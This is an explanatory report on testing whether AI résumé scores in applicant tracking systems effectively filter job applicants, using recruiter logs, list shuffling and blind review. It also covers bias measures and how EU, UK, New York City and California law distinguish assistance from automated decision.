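Defenders blame these failures on poor working conditions rather than human judgement itself. A reviewer who has time to read, information about the applicant and the tool, and authority to disagree can catch mistakes the software can't. For example, the recruiter might notice that the parser missed a payroll certificate, or phone the applicant to ask about Excel. Wilson and colleagues themselves want to keep people in the process because people are flexible and can be held responsible. They recommend testing the person and the software together and training reviewers to recognise bias.

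This reply is reasonable, but the experiments give it only limited support. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on each application when they had the weakest AI, and their accuracy was about three percentage points higher than without AI, but no higher than if they had accepted all of that AI's recommendations. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues tested knew that the generic AI could discriminate, but this general warning didn't make them less likely to follow it. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A reviewer probably needs information about the case at hand, such as which requirement the software marked as missing, and permission to act on it.

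*Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI law, argues that the assumed link between human intervention and fairness needs further thought. The Restworld study supports this caution, as it found that the platform's human reviewers were significantly less likely to shortlist migrants before AI was introduced, even after the researchers allowed for differences in experience and other characteristics. This penalty varied widely among reviewers.

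Overriding scores more often isn't necessarily better. *Decision Traces* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li as showing that employers made better hires when they limited managers' discretion in favour of algorithmic screening. Overrides help only when they correct mistaken recommendations. An employer that presents human review as a safeguard should be able to show that its reviewers correct errors, not just that its policy allows them to disagree.

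### What an agreement rate can't show

An employer might point out that its recruiters agree with the software 90% of the time. As with the recruiters who rarely corrected a matching service's predictions, this could mean that the scores are accurate or that the recruiters defer to them.

How often recruiters agree with the software depends on which applicants are counted. Suppose the software recommends the top 40 of 400 applicants, and the recruiter opens only those and invites eight. If every uninvited applicant counts as a rejection, the recruiter and the software agree on the eight invited applicants and the 360 whom neither selected, or 92% of the pool, although the recruiter never looked at the 360. Among the 40 applications the recruiter opened, agreement is only 20%. Even a recruiter who picked eight people at random from the whole pool would agree with the software about 88% of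 the time on average, because both leave out most applicants.

People and software can also agree because they use the same criteria. If the payroll job requires a certificate, both will probably prefer applicants who have one, whether or not the recruiter sees the score. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) examines this overlap using a model of two-stage hiring and data on nearly 800,000 applicants to eight technology firms. Equalising the selection of men and women at the algorithmic stage did little for diversity among hires when the algorithm's assessments correlated strongly with those of managers. The managers might not have been following the algorithm. Both could also share a mistaken preference, such as favouring applicants from a particular type of employer, so high agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right.

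In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the nearly perfect AI followed it 85% of the time. Recruiters without AI were right in 72% of cases, so they would have agreed with that AI about 72% of the time without seeing its advice. By this estimate, the advice itself added only about 13 percentage points of agreement.

Recruiters who were right 72% of the time would agree with the weakest AI, which was right 75% of the time, in about 61% of cases if they and the AI made their mistakes independently. The recruiters who saw this AI's advice followed it in only 53%. Some may have been second-guessing it, but an employer who looked only at the 53% could mistake this for ordinary independent judgement. To tell deference from shared judgement, an employer has to know what its recruiters would have decided about the same applicants without the score.

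## How to test whether a score is acting as a filter

The test uses the employer's logs, an experiment that reorders some applicant lists, and a review of a sample of unopened applications.

### Collect the records

The test needs one row of data for each application to each vacancy, with the following fields.

| Record | Why the employer needs it |
|---|---|
| Score or band, and the version of the scoring model | Scores from different versions may not be comparable |
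| Rank each time a recruiter loaded the list | Ranks change as people apply and as scores update |
| Sort order and filters in use at that moment | A filter may have hidden the applicant altogether |
| Whether, when and for how long a recruiter opened the application | A two-second opening is probably a misclick |
| How the recruiter got to it | A referral or a search by name bypasses the ranking |
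| Outcome, date, and whether a person or the software recorded it | Bulk rejections look like individual ones without this |

The rank at the time of viewing is probably the hardest to recover. An ATS may store only the current score, and an employer that tries to rebuild old lists from it will get some of them wrong. In that case it is better to start logging ranks now and wait for a few months of data.

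Opening an application is also an imperfect sign of reading it. A recruiter may read résumés in a preview pane, or download 40 at once, without the log recording any as opened. The employer can find out what the log records by watching one recruiter work for an hour. It should also separately count applicants who withdrew or failed a knockout rule, because their place in the list didn't matter.

A single vacancy rarely has enough data for this test. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in its 2022 fiscal year, according to its comment in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. That is about 29 per position. An employer with so few applicants per position has to combine data from many vacancies, preferably ones with similar numbers of applicants.

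### Plot the opening rate against rank

For each rank, the employer calculates the share of applications that recruiters opened across all vacancies. Grouping ranks in fives or tens smooths the curve of this share by rank.

The employer should define the effective cutoff before looking at the data. One option is the first rank from which the opening rate stays below 5%. In the earlier reading model, that is rank 64.

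A curve that averages over all recruiters can hide a cutoff. If half of them read everything and half stop at rank 40, the opening rate drops to 50% after rank 40 and never comes near 5%. Separate curves for each recruiter, or at least for busy and less busy ones, would reveal the cutoff.

Plotting the opening rate against the score can also help detect a filter. Recruiters who stop when they have enough people or run out of time will stop at very different scores depending on the strength of the pool. If the opening rate instead drops at a score of 70 in every vacancy, whether 70 corresponds to rank 30 or rank 150, someone has probably set a filter at 70.

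The employer can then calculate the share of rejected applicants whose applications nobody opened. In the payroll example, the recruiter rejects 392 people and has opened 32 of their applications, so the share is 360 ÷ 392, or 92%. This share doesn't show why the applications went unread. A recruiter who ignored the score and read the first 40 applications in order of arrival would produce the same 92%.

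### Look for jumps at page breaks and band edges

The software usually gives the applicants ranked 25th and 26th almost the same score. But if the list shows 25 applicants per page, the recruiter has to click to the next page to see the 26th.

Suppose that each page lists 25 applicants and that, over 200 vacancies, recruiters opened 62% of the applications at rank 25 and 41% of those at rank 26. That is a drop of 21 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10. If the opening rate falls by only one or two points from one rank to the next elsewhere on the curve, the page break accounts for most of the drop. The logs have to show how many applicants each recruiter had on a page, since some systems let users change this.

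The same comparison works at the edge of a band, as in Barach and colleagues' study of the "recommended" label, but the employer has to allow for the general slope of the curve. If the "strong match" band ends where the page does, the employer can't separate the two effects without changing the page length.

A jump is convincing evidence of a filter, but only for applicants near the page break or band edge. A smooth curve doesn't rule out a filter, because recruiters who each stop abruptly but at different points produce a gradual decline overall.

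### Shuffle the list for some vacancies

The most direct test is to change the order and see whether different people get interviews. The employer randomly picks some of its new vacancies and shows their applicants in random order, while the rest keep the usual score order. It should randomise whole vacancies, because applicants to the same job compete for the same interview places. The software still calculates and stores the scores in both groups.

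Suppose the average vacancy in each group has 400 applicants and eight interviews, with the following results.

| | List in score order | List in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews that went to the 40 highest scorers | 8 | 2 |
| Chance of an interview for each of them | 20% | 5% |
| Interviews that went to the other 360 applicants | 0 | 6 |
| Chance of an interview for each of them | 0% | 1.7% |

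The 40 highest scorers are a tenth of the pool, so if the score were unrelated to what recruiters want, they would get an average of about 0.8 of an interview out of the eight when the list is in random order. They got two, so each was three times as likely to get an interview as each of the other applicants. The score therefore contains some useful information. But when the list was sorted by score, they got all eight interviews, so about six of the eight depended on the order of the list.

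With 20 vacancies in each group, the employer would have 160 interviews per group, enough to detect a difference this large. That sample is far too small to detect an effect of about two percentage points, the size Filippas and colleagues found with more than 100,000 employers.

Recruiters can undo the random order by sorting the list again, so the employer should lock the sort menu during the test or at least record each use of it. If the scores stay visible, recruiters may also skip through a randomly ordered list to find high scores. Hiding the scores in some of the random-order vacancies would show how much this happens. Another group of vacancies, with the usual order but no visible scores, would help measure how much recruiters defer to the scores when judging the applications they open.

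If the score is useful, reading applications in random order takes longer. In the earlier example, the score cut the expected reading depth from 40 applications to 16, so shuffling would add 24 applications, or 48 minutes, to each vacancy. An employer that cannot spare the time can shuffle only the middle of the list, for example ranks 31 to 50. Many applicants' scores there differ by less than the scoring error, so their original order is hard to defend. Comparing applicants shuffled into ranks 31 to 35 with those shuffled into ranks 46 to 50 then gives the position effect near the cutoff, where it matters most.

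### Estimate how many qualified applicants went unread

The shuffling test shows whether order matters, but someone has to read a sample of the unread applications to find out whether those applicants were any good.

The employer draws 60 of the 360 unread applications at random and gives them to a reviewer who sees no score, rank or outcome. It defines "qualified" beforehand, using the requirements in the posting. At two minutes each, the review takes two hours. Suppose the reviewer finds nine qualified people, or 15%. The estimate for all the unread applications is

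360 × 9/60 = 54

A sample of 60 leaves a lot of uncertainty. With p for the share in the sample, n for its size and N for the number of unread applications, the standard error of the total is

N × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)) = 360 × 0.046 × 0.914 ≈ 15

The last factor corrects for the sample being a sizeable part of the whole. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, or about 24 to 84 people.

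This formula becomes unreliable when the count is close to zero. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, use the Wilson score interval for proportions from small samples, which gives about 31 to 90 here. A review of 60 that finds no qualified applicants is still compatible with about 16 among the 360. Doubling the sample to 120 would take another two hours and narrow the formula's range to about 35 to 73 if the share stayed at 15%.

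The employer had only eight interview places, so if the pool contained 62 qualified people, 54 of them would have missed out under any procedure. The estimated number of missed candidates therefore matters less than how the unread applications compare with those the recruiter opened. The recruiter found eight acceptable people among 40, or 20%, compared with 15% in the unread sample. If that small gap is real, the score hardly separated good applicants from others, and the people who got interviews did so largely because of their place in the list. If only 1% of the unread sample had been acceptable, the employer could reasonably defend stopping at 40.

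With samples this small, however, a gap of five percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points. The recruiter and the reviewer may also have applied different standards. The employer can fix this by mixing the 40 opened applications, unmarked, into the reviewer's pile. Having a second reviewer read the same pile would show how much the result depends on the reviewer.

### Compare groups at the depth recruiters reach

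A score can treat two groups almost equally across the whole pool but very unequally at the top. Suppose the 400 payroll applicants include 200 people from each group, and the recruiter reads the top 40.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | |
| Above the median score | 105 (52.5%) | 95 (47.5%) | 0.90 |
| In the top 40 | 28 (14%) | 12 (6%) | 0.43 |

The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. At the median it is 47.5 ÷ 52.5, or 0.90. In the top 40 it is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. Members of group B are therefore less than half as likely to have a recruiter open their application, even though the two groups' typical scores are nearly the same.

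This doesn't require unusual data. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, group A could have a mean of 65.9 and a standard deviation of 14.6, and group B a mean of 64.3 and a standard deviation of 11.2. The means differ by less than two points. Group A's scores are more spread out, so it has more members near the top and bottom of the list, but the recruiter reads only the top.

New York City requires yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. For tools that score applicants, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the "scoring rate" as the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor has to calculate this rate for each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and for their combinations, and then calculate the impact ratios. In the example, the auditor would report 0.90,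 and the required calculation would not reveal the 0.43.

For tools that select people or sort them into groups, the auditor instead uses the selection rate, the share of a category that moves forward or receives a given classification, and repeats the calculation for each classification. If an ATS labels 60 applicants "strong match", the audit would compare how often people in each category get that label. This would be much closer to what the recruiter reads. The same underlying score could therefore look better or worse depending on whether the auditor treats the tool as scoring or classifying applicants. The rule requires these calculations as a minimum, so an employer can ask its auditor to add the ratio at the employer's effective cutoff.

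In January 2023, before the city adopted the rule, the AI auditing company Holistic AI warned city officials that the median can mislead when the distribution of scores has two peaks. A comment in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected more broadly that impact ratios alone don't show whether the scores are valid. That objection also applies to the 0.43. If group A really had more qualified payroll officers, some of the gap would reflect the requirements of the job. The employer can also use the blind review to compare the share of qualified people in each group, provided it samples enough from both.

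### The four-fifths rule and small numbers

The usual standard for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The payroll score meets this standard at the median but falls far short of it in the top 40. New York City's rule requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

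The rule's official status is changing. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sent a final rule to the White House for review on 16 October 2026. It would rescind the interpretive parts of the EEOC's version of the guidelines, which likely include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. The rescission would not by itself end claims over unequal effects, because these arise under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Separate proposals could remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data, and an employer that stopped collecting it would find it hard to compare groups.

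The four-fifths rule works badly as a statistical test when the numbers are small. Suppose an employer picks eight of the 400 applicants for interview by lottery. Only an even split of four and four passes, because a split of five and three gives a ratio of 0.60, so the lottery would fail the rule about 72% of the time. If the lottery chose a top 40, a split of 22 and 18 would pass and one of 23 and 17 would fail, and the lottery would fail about 40% of the time. Pooling the top 40s from ten such vacancies reduces the false alarm rate to about 2%.

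The example for scored tools in the Rules of the City of New York's *Bias Audit* has the same problem. It covers 168 applicants, and some of its categories contain only four people. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives them a ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would be 0.67. An auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, but that exception doesn't cover these four men, who make up 2.4%.

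With large numbers of applicants, by contrast, a tool can pass the four-fifths rule even when chance is unlikely to explain the gap between groups. In the city's example of a tool that selects applicants, 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants move forward. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.84, which passes the rule, but a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if both groups were equally likely to be selected.

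A significance test should therefore accompany the ratio. Yashwant and colleagues use Fisher's exact test, which is valid even when the counts are small. It calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. That probability is about 1% for the split of 28 and 12 in the top 40, and about 37% for the split of 105 and 95 above the median, so the difference at the median could easily be chance. A significant result makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the gap reflects real differences in qualifications.

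### Measures that discount by rank

A test with a cutoff at rank 40 treats applicants at ranks 41 and 400 the same. Exposure measures avoid a cutoff by giving every rank a weight that shrinks further down the list. Yashwant and colleagues credit the computer scientists Singh and Joachims with arguing in 2018 that fairness in a ranking should be judged by exposure, because people near the top get a disproportionate share of recruiters' attention whether or not anyone hires them.

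A common weight in research on search engines is

weight at rank k = 1 ÷ log₂(k + 1)

The weight falls from 1 at rank 1 to 0.5 at rank 3, 0.19 at rank 40 and 0.12 at rank 300. A group's average exposure is the sum of its members' weights divided by the size of the group. The ratio of two groups' averages works like an impact ratio.

This particular weight can hide a filter. In the payroll example, if the two groups are evenly mixed within each of three bands (ranks 1 to 40, ranks 41 to 200, and everyone below), the exposure ratio is about 0.92, which is higher than the ratio at the median. The formula gives the applicant at rank 300 about an eighth as much attention as the one at rank 1, but the recruiter never gets that far. More than 80% of the exposure in the calculation goes to applicants whose résumés nobody opens.

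An employer with logs can use its measured opening rates instead of the formula. If recruiters open every application down to rank 40 and none below, the exposure ratio is 0.43, the same as in the table. If the opening rate declines gradually, as in the earlier reading model, the measured rates capture the decline and nobody has to choose a cutoff.

### Change the résumé and see whether its rank changes

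The group comparison uses real applicants, who differ in many ways besides their group. A counterfactual test, like the one Tan and colleagues ran on scores, keeps qualifications fixed and changes only the signals of identity. Yashwant and colleagues propose a version for ATS rankings.

Their method has a language model write a set of résumés with no name, age or other personal details, some that match the job and some that clearly do not. The model then writes versions of each résumé that add signals of sex, origin, age, place of residence, language or disability. The unsuitable candidates are included to catch a system that raises the score of everyone with a certain signal, since it would promote unqualified people from that group but never demote qualified ones.

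The demonstration used five jobs, 100 basic résumés and nine sets of identity signals. An embedding model ranked the candidates for each job by cosine similarity. Yashwant and colleagues set the thresholds before calculating the results, and checked nine measures for each of the ten versions (one neutral and nine with identity signals). Of the 90 checks, 86 passed, four were borderline and none failed.

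Scores changed by an average of only 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ranks changed by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100, and roughly one or two of the ten people on the shortlist dropped off it. The version with signals of an older woman with a disability had the largest changes in both score and rank, and its average score went up slightly. Three of the four borderline results concerned how well the ranking put matching candidates first, and one of those was for the neutral résumés, so it had nothing to do with identity.

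The finding that tiny changes in score can move people several places fits the earlier calculation of how precise a top 40 is. But the design has a serious gap as a test for discrimination, because Yashwant and colleagues ranked the 100 résumés of each version only against one another. If the software took five points off every older applicant's score, the order within an all-older list would stay the same. All the checks on ranks and shortlists would pass, and only the comparison of scores could reveal the penalty. Their impact ratio, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, likewise measures how many of the original top ten stay there when everyone's identity changes, not whether one group loses places to another.

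The demonstration also doesn't separate the effect of identity from ordinary noise. Each version changed several signals at once, and none reworded the résumé without adding a signal. The thresholds are lenient, since the system still passes if two of the ten people on a shortlist lose their places. Yashwant and colleagues ran the experiment once, on synthetic résumés, and say it needs repeating before anyone relies on such results externally. Six of the seven authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, and the code and data are not public.

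An employer can avoid the main gap by changing an identity signal in one résumé at a time, putting the résumé back into the original list of 400, and counting how often the change moves the applicant across the effective cutoff. To measure how much of that movement is noise, the employer can reword the same résumé without changing any identity signal and count again.

The details of the résumés also matter. Tan and colleagues gave their basic résumés small weaknesses so that scores could rise as well as fall. They found that the languages an applicant listed revealed ethnicity. With all the signals present, Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 out of 1 on an accuracy measure, but it scored 0.13 without any of them. Removing only hobbies and activities hardly changed its accuracy. A test that changes only names would miss any effect of the listed languages.

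### Which results indicate a filter

Some of these results suggest by themselves that the score is acting as a filter, but others may have another explanation, which a further check can confirm or rule out.

| Result | What it indicates | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different people get interviews when the order is random | The order by score acts as a filter | Nothing further, if there were enough vacancies |
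| The opening rate drops sharply at a band edge | The label acts as a filter for people near the edge | Hiding the labels, to measure the effect further away |
| The opening rate falls to almost zero down a sorted list | Probably a filter, unless recruiters chose on other grounds, such as job title | Random order |
| Most rejected applicants' résumés stayed closed | Recruiters stop early, under whatever order they use | The sort settings in the log |
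| Recruiters open everything but rarely invite low scorers | Either an accurate score or deference | Hiding the scores |
| The unread pile contains qualified people | Either poor ranking or more good applicants than places | Blind review of opened applications too |
| A low impact ratio in the top 40 | Unequal access, if recruiters read only that part | More vacancies, and qualification rates by group |

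To show that its score is informational, an employer needs evidence that recruiters open low-ranked applications about as often as high-ranked ones, and that shuffling the list hardly changes who gets interviews. Finding "no significant difference" across five vacancies isn't enough, because a test that small would miss many real effects.

If recruiters read only 40 of 400 applications and shuffling the list doesn't appear to change who they invite, the experiment has probably failed. The first 40 applications in a shuffled list are a random tenth of the pool, so the invitations should change. Most likely, the recruiters sorted the list by score again.

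Results also go out of date as recruiters' workload, the scoring model and the number of applicants change. Once the logging is in place, the opening-rate plot is easy enough to produce every month, and a sudden change in it is a good reason to repeat the shuffling and the blind review.

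## How laws separate assistance from decision

An employer with good logs can work out how far its résumé score determined who got an interview. Whether the score legally counts as a decision depends on the wording of each statute. Some laws apply only when software decides without a person, others apply once it influences a person's decision, and discrimination law mostly concerns which groups got through.

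The payroll vacancy shows how much these tests differ. The recruiter reads the 40 highest-scoring applications, invites eight people and rejects 32. After the employer hires someone, the recruiter rejects the remaining 360 applications in one batch without opening them. Nobody set a score threshold, and the employer's written procedure makes the recruiter responsible for every decision. Suppose also that a trained model or a language model calculates the score, because some of these laws don't cover simpler formulas.

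### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has made it harder for employers to argue that the list falls outside Article 22 because a recruiter is in charge of it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied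 information and that its customers made the decisions, which is also how vendors of hiring software describe their role.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It considered the second condition met because the credit agency SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. On the third, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. It therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

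The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In the payroll example, a low place in the list led to rejection in all 360 cases. The recruiter also rejected 32 of the top 40, just as a bank can turn down someone with a good credit score for other reasons. On this reading, the employer made 360 automated decisions and 40 human ones.

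The employer could reasonably reply that no particular score led to rejection, because the recruiter chose where to stop and might have reached the same applicant in a smaller pool. But the recruiter chose only how many applications to read and made no judgement about any of the 360 people. The employer could also reply that the SCHUFA case involved three parties, while an employer usually answers for both the score and the rejection, so the gap that worried the CJEU may not arise. This weakens the comparison but also makes it less necessary, because a court could treat the employer's rejection of 360 unread applications as the automated decision, whatever it thought of the score.

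Article 22 therefore probably applies, although the SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle how much it matters that the recruiter chooses where to stop reading down the ranked list. Whether an employer draws strongly on a score is largely a question of fact, so a court could decide the case on the employer's own logs. An employer would have a good defence if its recruiters opened low-ranked applications as often as high-ranked ones.

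If Article 22 applies, the employer needs an exception. The CJEU described the article as a prohibition in principle, which an employer can breach even if no applicant objects. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent from job applicants is a weak basis, because they may fear being rejected if they refuse.

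Necessity is a more promising justification for the employer. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data-protection authorities gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically draw up a shortlist without automation. One vacancy with 400 applications hardly meets that standard, but an employer whose recruiter handles 13 such vacancies at once has a better argument. Even then, applicants can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, and the employer must give them meaningful information about the logic of the score.

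### The AI Act and the exception for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so it makes little difference whether the recruiter reads 40 applications or all 400. Point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, covers recruitment and selection, in particular targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Employers may use such "high-risk" systems, but they and the vendors have extra duties.

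A vendor can exempt its system under Article 6(3) if it concludes that the system does no more than perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or perform a task that prepares for an assessment. The last condition seems to fit informational scoring best, since vendors say that the score only helps the recruiter prepare to assess candidates.

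The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject that argument. An output can count as preparatory if it is general background, such as references to the relevant legal provisions. The exception for preparatory tasks doesn't apply if the system recommends an outcome or evaluates a particular case. Scoring and ranking aren't narrow procedural tasks either, because they involve a value judgement.

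Under the draft, analysis that influences who reaches later stages also "operates de facto as filtering". A system that evaluates candidates falls under point 4(a) if it appreciably influences the decision, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. One of the draft's examples is a matching tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list and labels such as "high fit". The European Commission classifies the tool as high-risk because recruiters use its scores as a primary input, even though they can override it.

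Vendors also can't use any of the exceptions for a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work or reliability. A compatibility score does this almost by definition.

The draft also lists ATS tools that can qualify for an exemption because they check a professional licence against an official register, schedule interviews, or organise CV information into a searchable database. But a tool loses its exemption if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences decisions. A parser that might be exempt when sold by itself would therefore not be exempt when it feeds a compatibility score.

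The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a simple formula, such as a list of keywords with weights the employer chose by hand, may not count as AI under the Act. An employer could avoid the Act by switching to this cruder method, but the GDPR would still apply, because it has no inference requirement.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends heavily on how the vendor describes it. According to the European Commission, a system still counts as high-risk if the vendor's examples or sales materials promote a use that the terms of service exclude. An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants can also take on the vendor's legal duties, because it has changed the system's purpose.

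These duties include human oversight. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias. Employers will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they use it. None of these provisions requires the recruiter to open all 400 applications. The log-keeping duty may be the most useful for this problem, if the logs record what recruiters saw and opened.

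None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers set a fixed date instead of tying it to the publication of technical standards, so employers shouldn't count on another delay.

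A product on the market before 2 December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Vendors often replace the language model behind a score, and it is unclear whether this counts as a significant change. Depending on the answer, the rule could exempt many existing systems for years, or very few.

The draft guidelines may also change. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* gives 23 June 2026 as the closing date for the public consultation. Even the final version won't bind the courts, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

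### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The relevant parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026, according to Maxwell's *You're Hired*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

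According to DLA Piper's summary of the ICO's position, human involvement is meaningful only if the person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Approving the decision without considering it doesn't count.

The payroll recruiter had the authority to open any application and the competence to judge it. The employer could argue that this is enough, because the test concerns what the recruiter could have done. But the ICO also expects involvement to be active, and the recruiter's only action on the 360 applications was to reject them together. *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, calls CV screening and candidate-ranking tools a "textbook example" of automated decision-making. That is probably right for those 360 applications, though it goes too far for the 40 the recruiter read.

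The consequences are milder than in the EU. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer may let software reject applicants if the employer tells them about the decision and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

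The looser rules don't apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or trade-union membership. This exception could matter in recruitment because an applicant who lists volunteering at a mosque has revealed something about their religion. Tan and colleagues found that such details can change a language model's score. An employer that wants to use the looser rules would need to know whether its software ignores these details.

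The time needed to provide a right to contest decisions depends on how many applicants use it. If one in ten of the 360 rejected applicants asked for a human review, the recruiter would need another 72 minutes at two minutes each. If all of them asked, it would take 12 hours. Few will ask if the rejection email implies that a person considered their application. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the regulator believes employers need more safeguards than its evidence suggests they have.

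The ICO published its recruitment report on 31 March 2026 and began consulting on new guidance the same day. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. The code could still change how much a reviewer must read for human involvement to count as meaningful.

### New York City's three-part definition

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer using such a tool for a job in the city must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Fines start at $500 for a first violation (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

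"Substantially assist" sounds broad, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed it when it adopted its rules in 2023. A tool is covered only if the employer uses its output, such as a score or ranking, in at least one of three ways:

1. The employer relies solely on the output and considers no other factors.
2. The output is one of several criteria, and the employer gives it more weight than any other.
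3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

The first part fits the 360 unread applicants well, because only their place in the list separated them from the 40 whose applications the recruiter opened. The employer would answer that it also considered experience and qualifications. This is true of the process as a whole, but the recruiter considered them only for those 40.

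The second part is harder to apply because the recruiter never assigned any weights. Yet an applicant near the bottom couldn't make up for a low score with a payroll certificate or ten years' experience, since the recruiter never saw either. The score therefore seems to have outweighed everything else for these applicants. An employer that had shuffled some of its lists could measure this. The third part doesn't apply, because the recruiter had reached no conclusion about the 360 applicants for the score to overrule.

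The employer's best argument may instead rest on the rules' definition of screening as determining whether someone should be selected or should advance. The employer could say that the software only sorted a list, and that leaving an application unopened isn't a determination. The batch rejection at the end makes this less convincing, but the rules don't address the point directly.

They also cover only techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. If the employer chose the keywords and weights itself, the law would not cover the tool, even if the recruiter read only the top of the list.

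### How employers can place themselves outside the law

In New York City, the employer initially decides whether the law covers its tool. If it decides that the score carries less weight than the recruiter's reading, it doesn't commission an audit or publish anything, so outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer with no such tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice telling candidates about the tool.

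The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some surely had no scoring software, and others may have used it in a way that fell outside the definition. A missing report doesn't show whether an employer complied, which is the problem the title refers to. At the low end of survey estimates, a quarter of US employers screen or rank applicants with AI. At that rate, about 98 of the 391 would have done so. The gap between 98 and 18 is suggestive, but the surveys covered different employers and defined AI screening more broadly than the city does.

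The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined enforcement of Local Law 144 in a December 2025 report. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The word "potential" matters because the auditors also had limited means of finding out how each company used its scores.

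A state audit called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists poor complaint handling, incomplete documentation and little proactive enforcement among the audit's findings. The city department that enforces the law agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, so the risk for employers may grow.

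More inspections would catch companies that ignore the law, but its definition would still be hard to apply. To find out whether a score outweighed other criteria, an inspector would need to see which applications recruiters opened, and the published audits don't include that information.

### Two sets of rules in California

California has two sets of rules, which apply under very different conditions. The state's Civil Rights Council writes one set, the employment-discrimination regulations, and amended it effective 1 October 2025. These regulations now cover any computational process that makes a decision about employment or "facilitates human decision making". Their examples include software that screens résumés for particular terms, so they cover even a hand-made keyword score.

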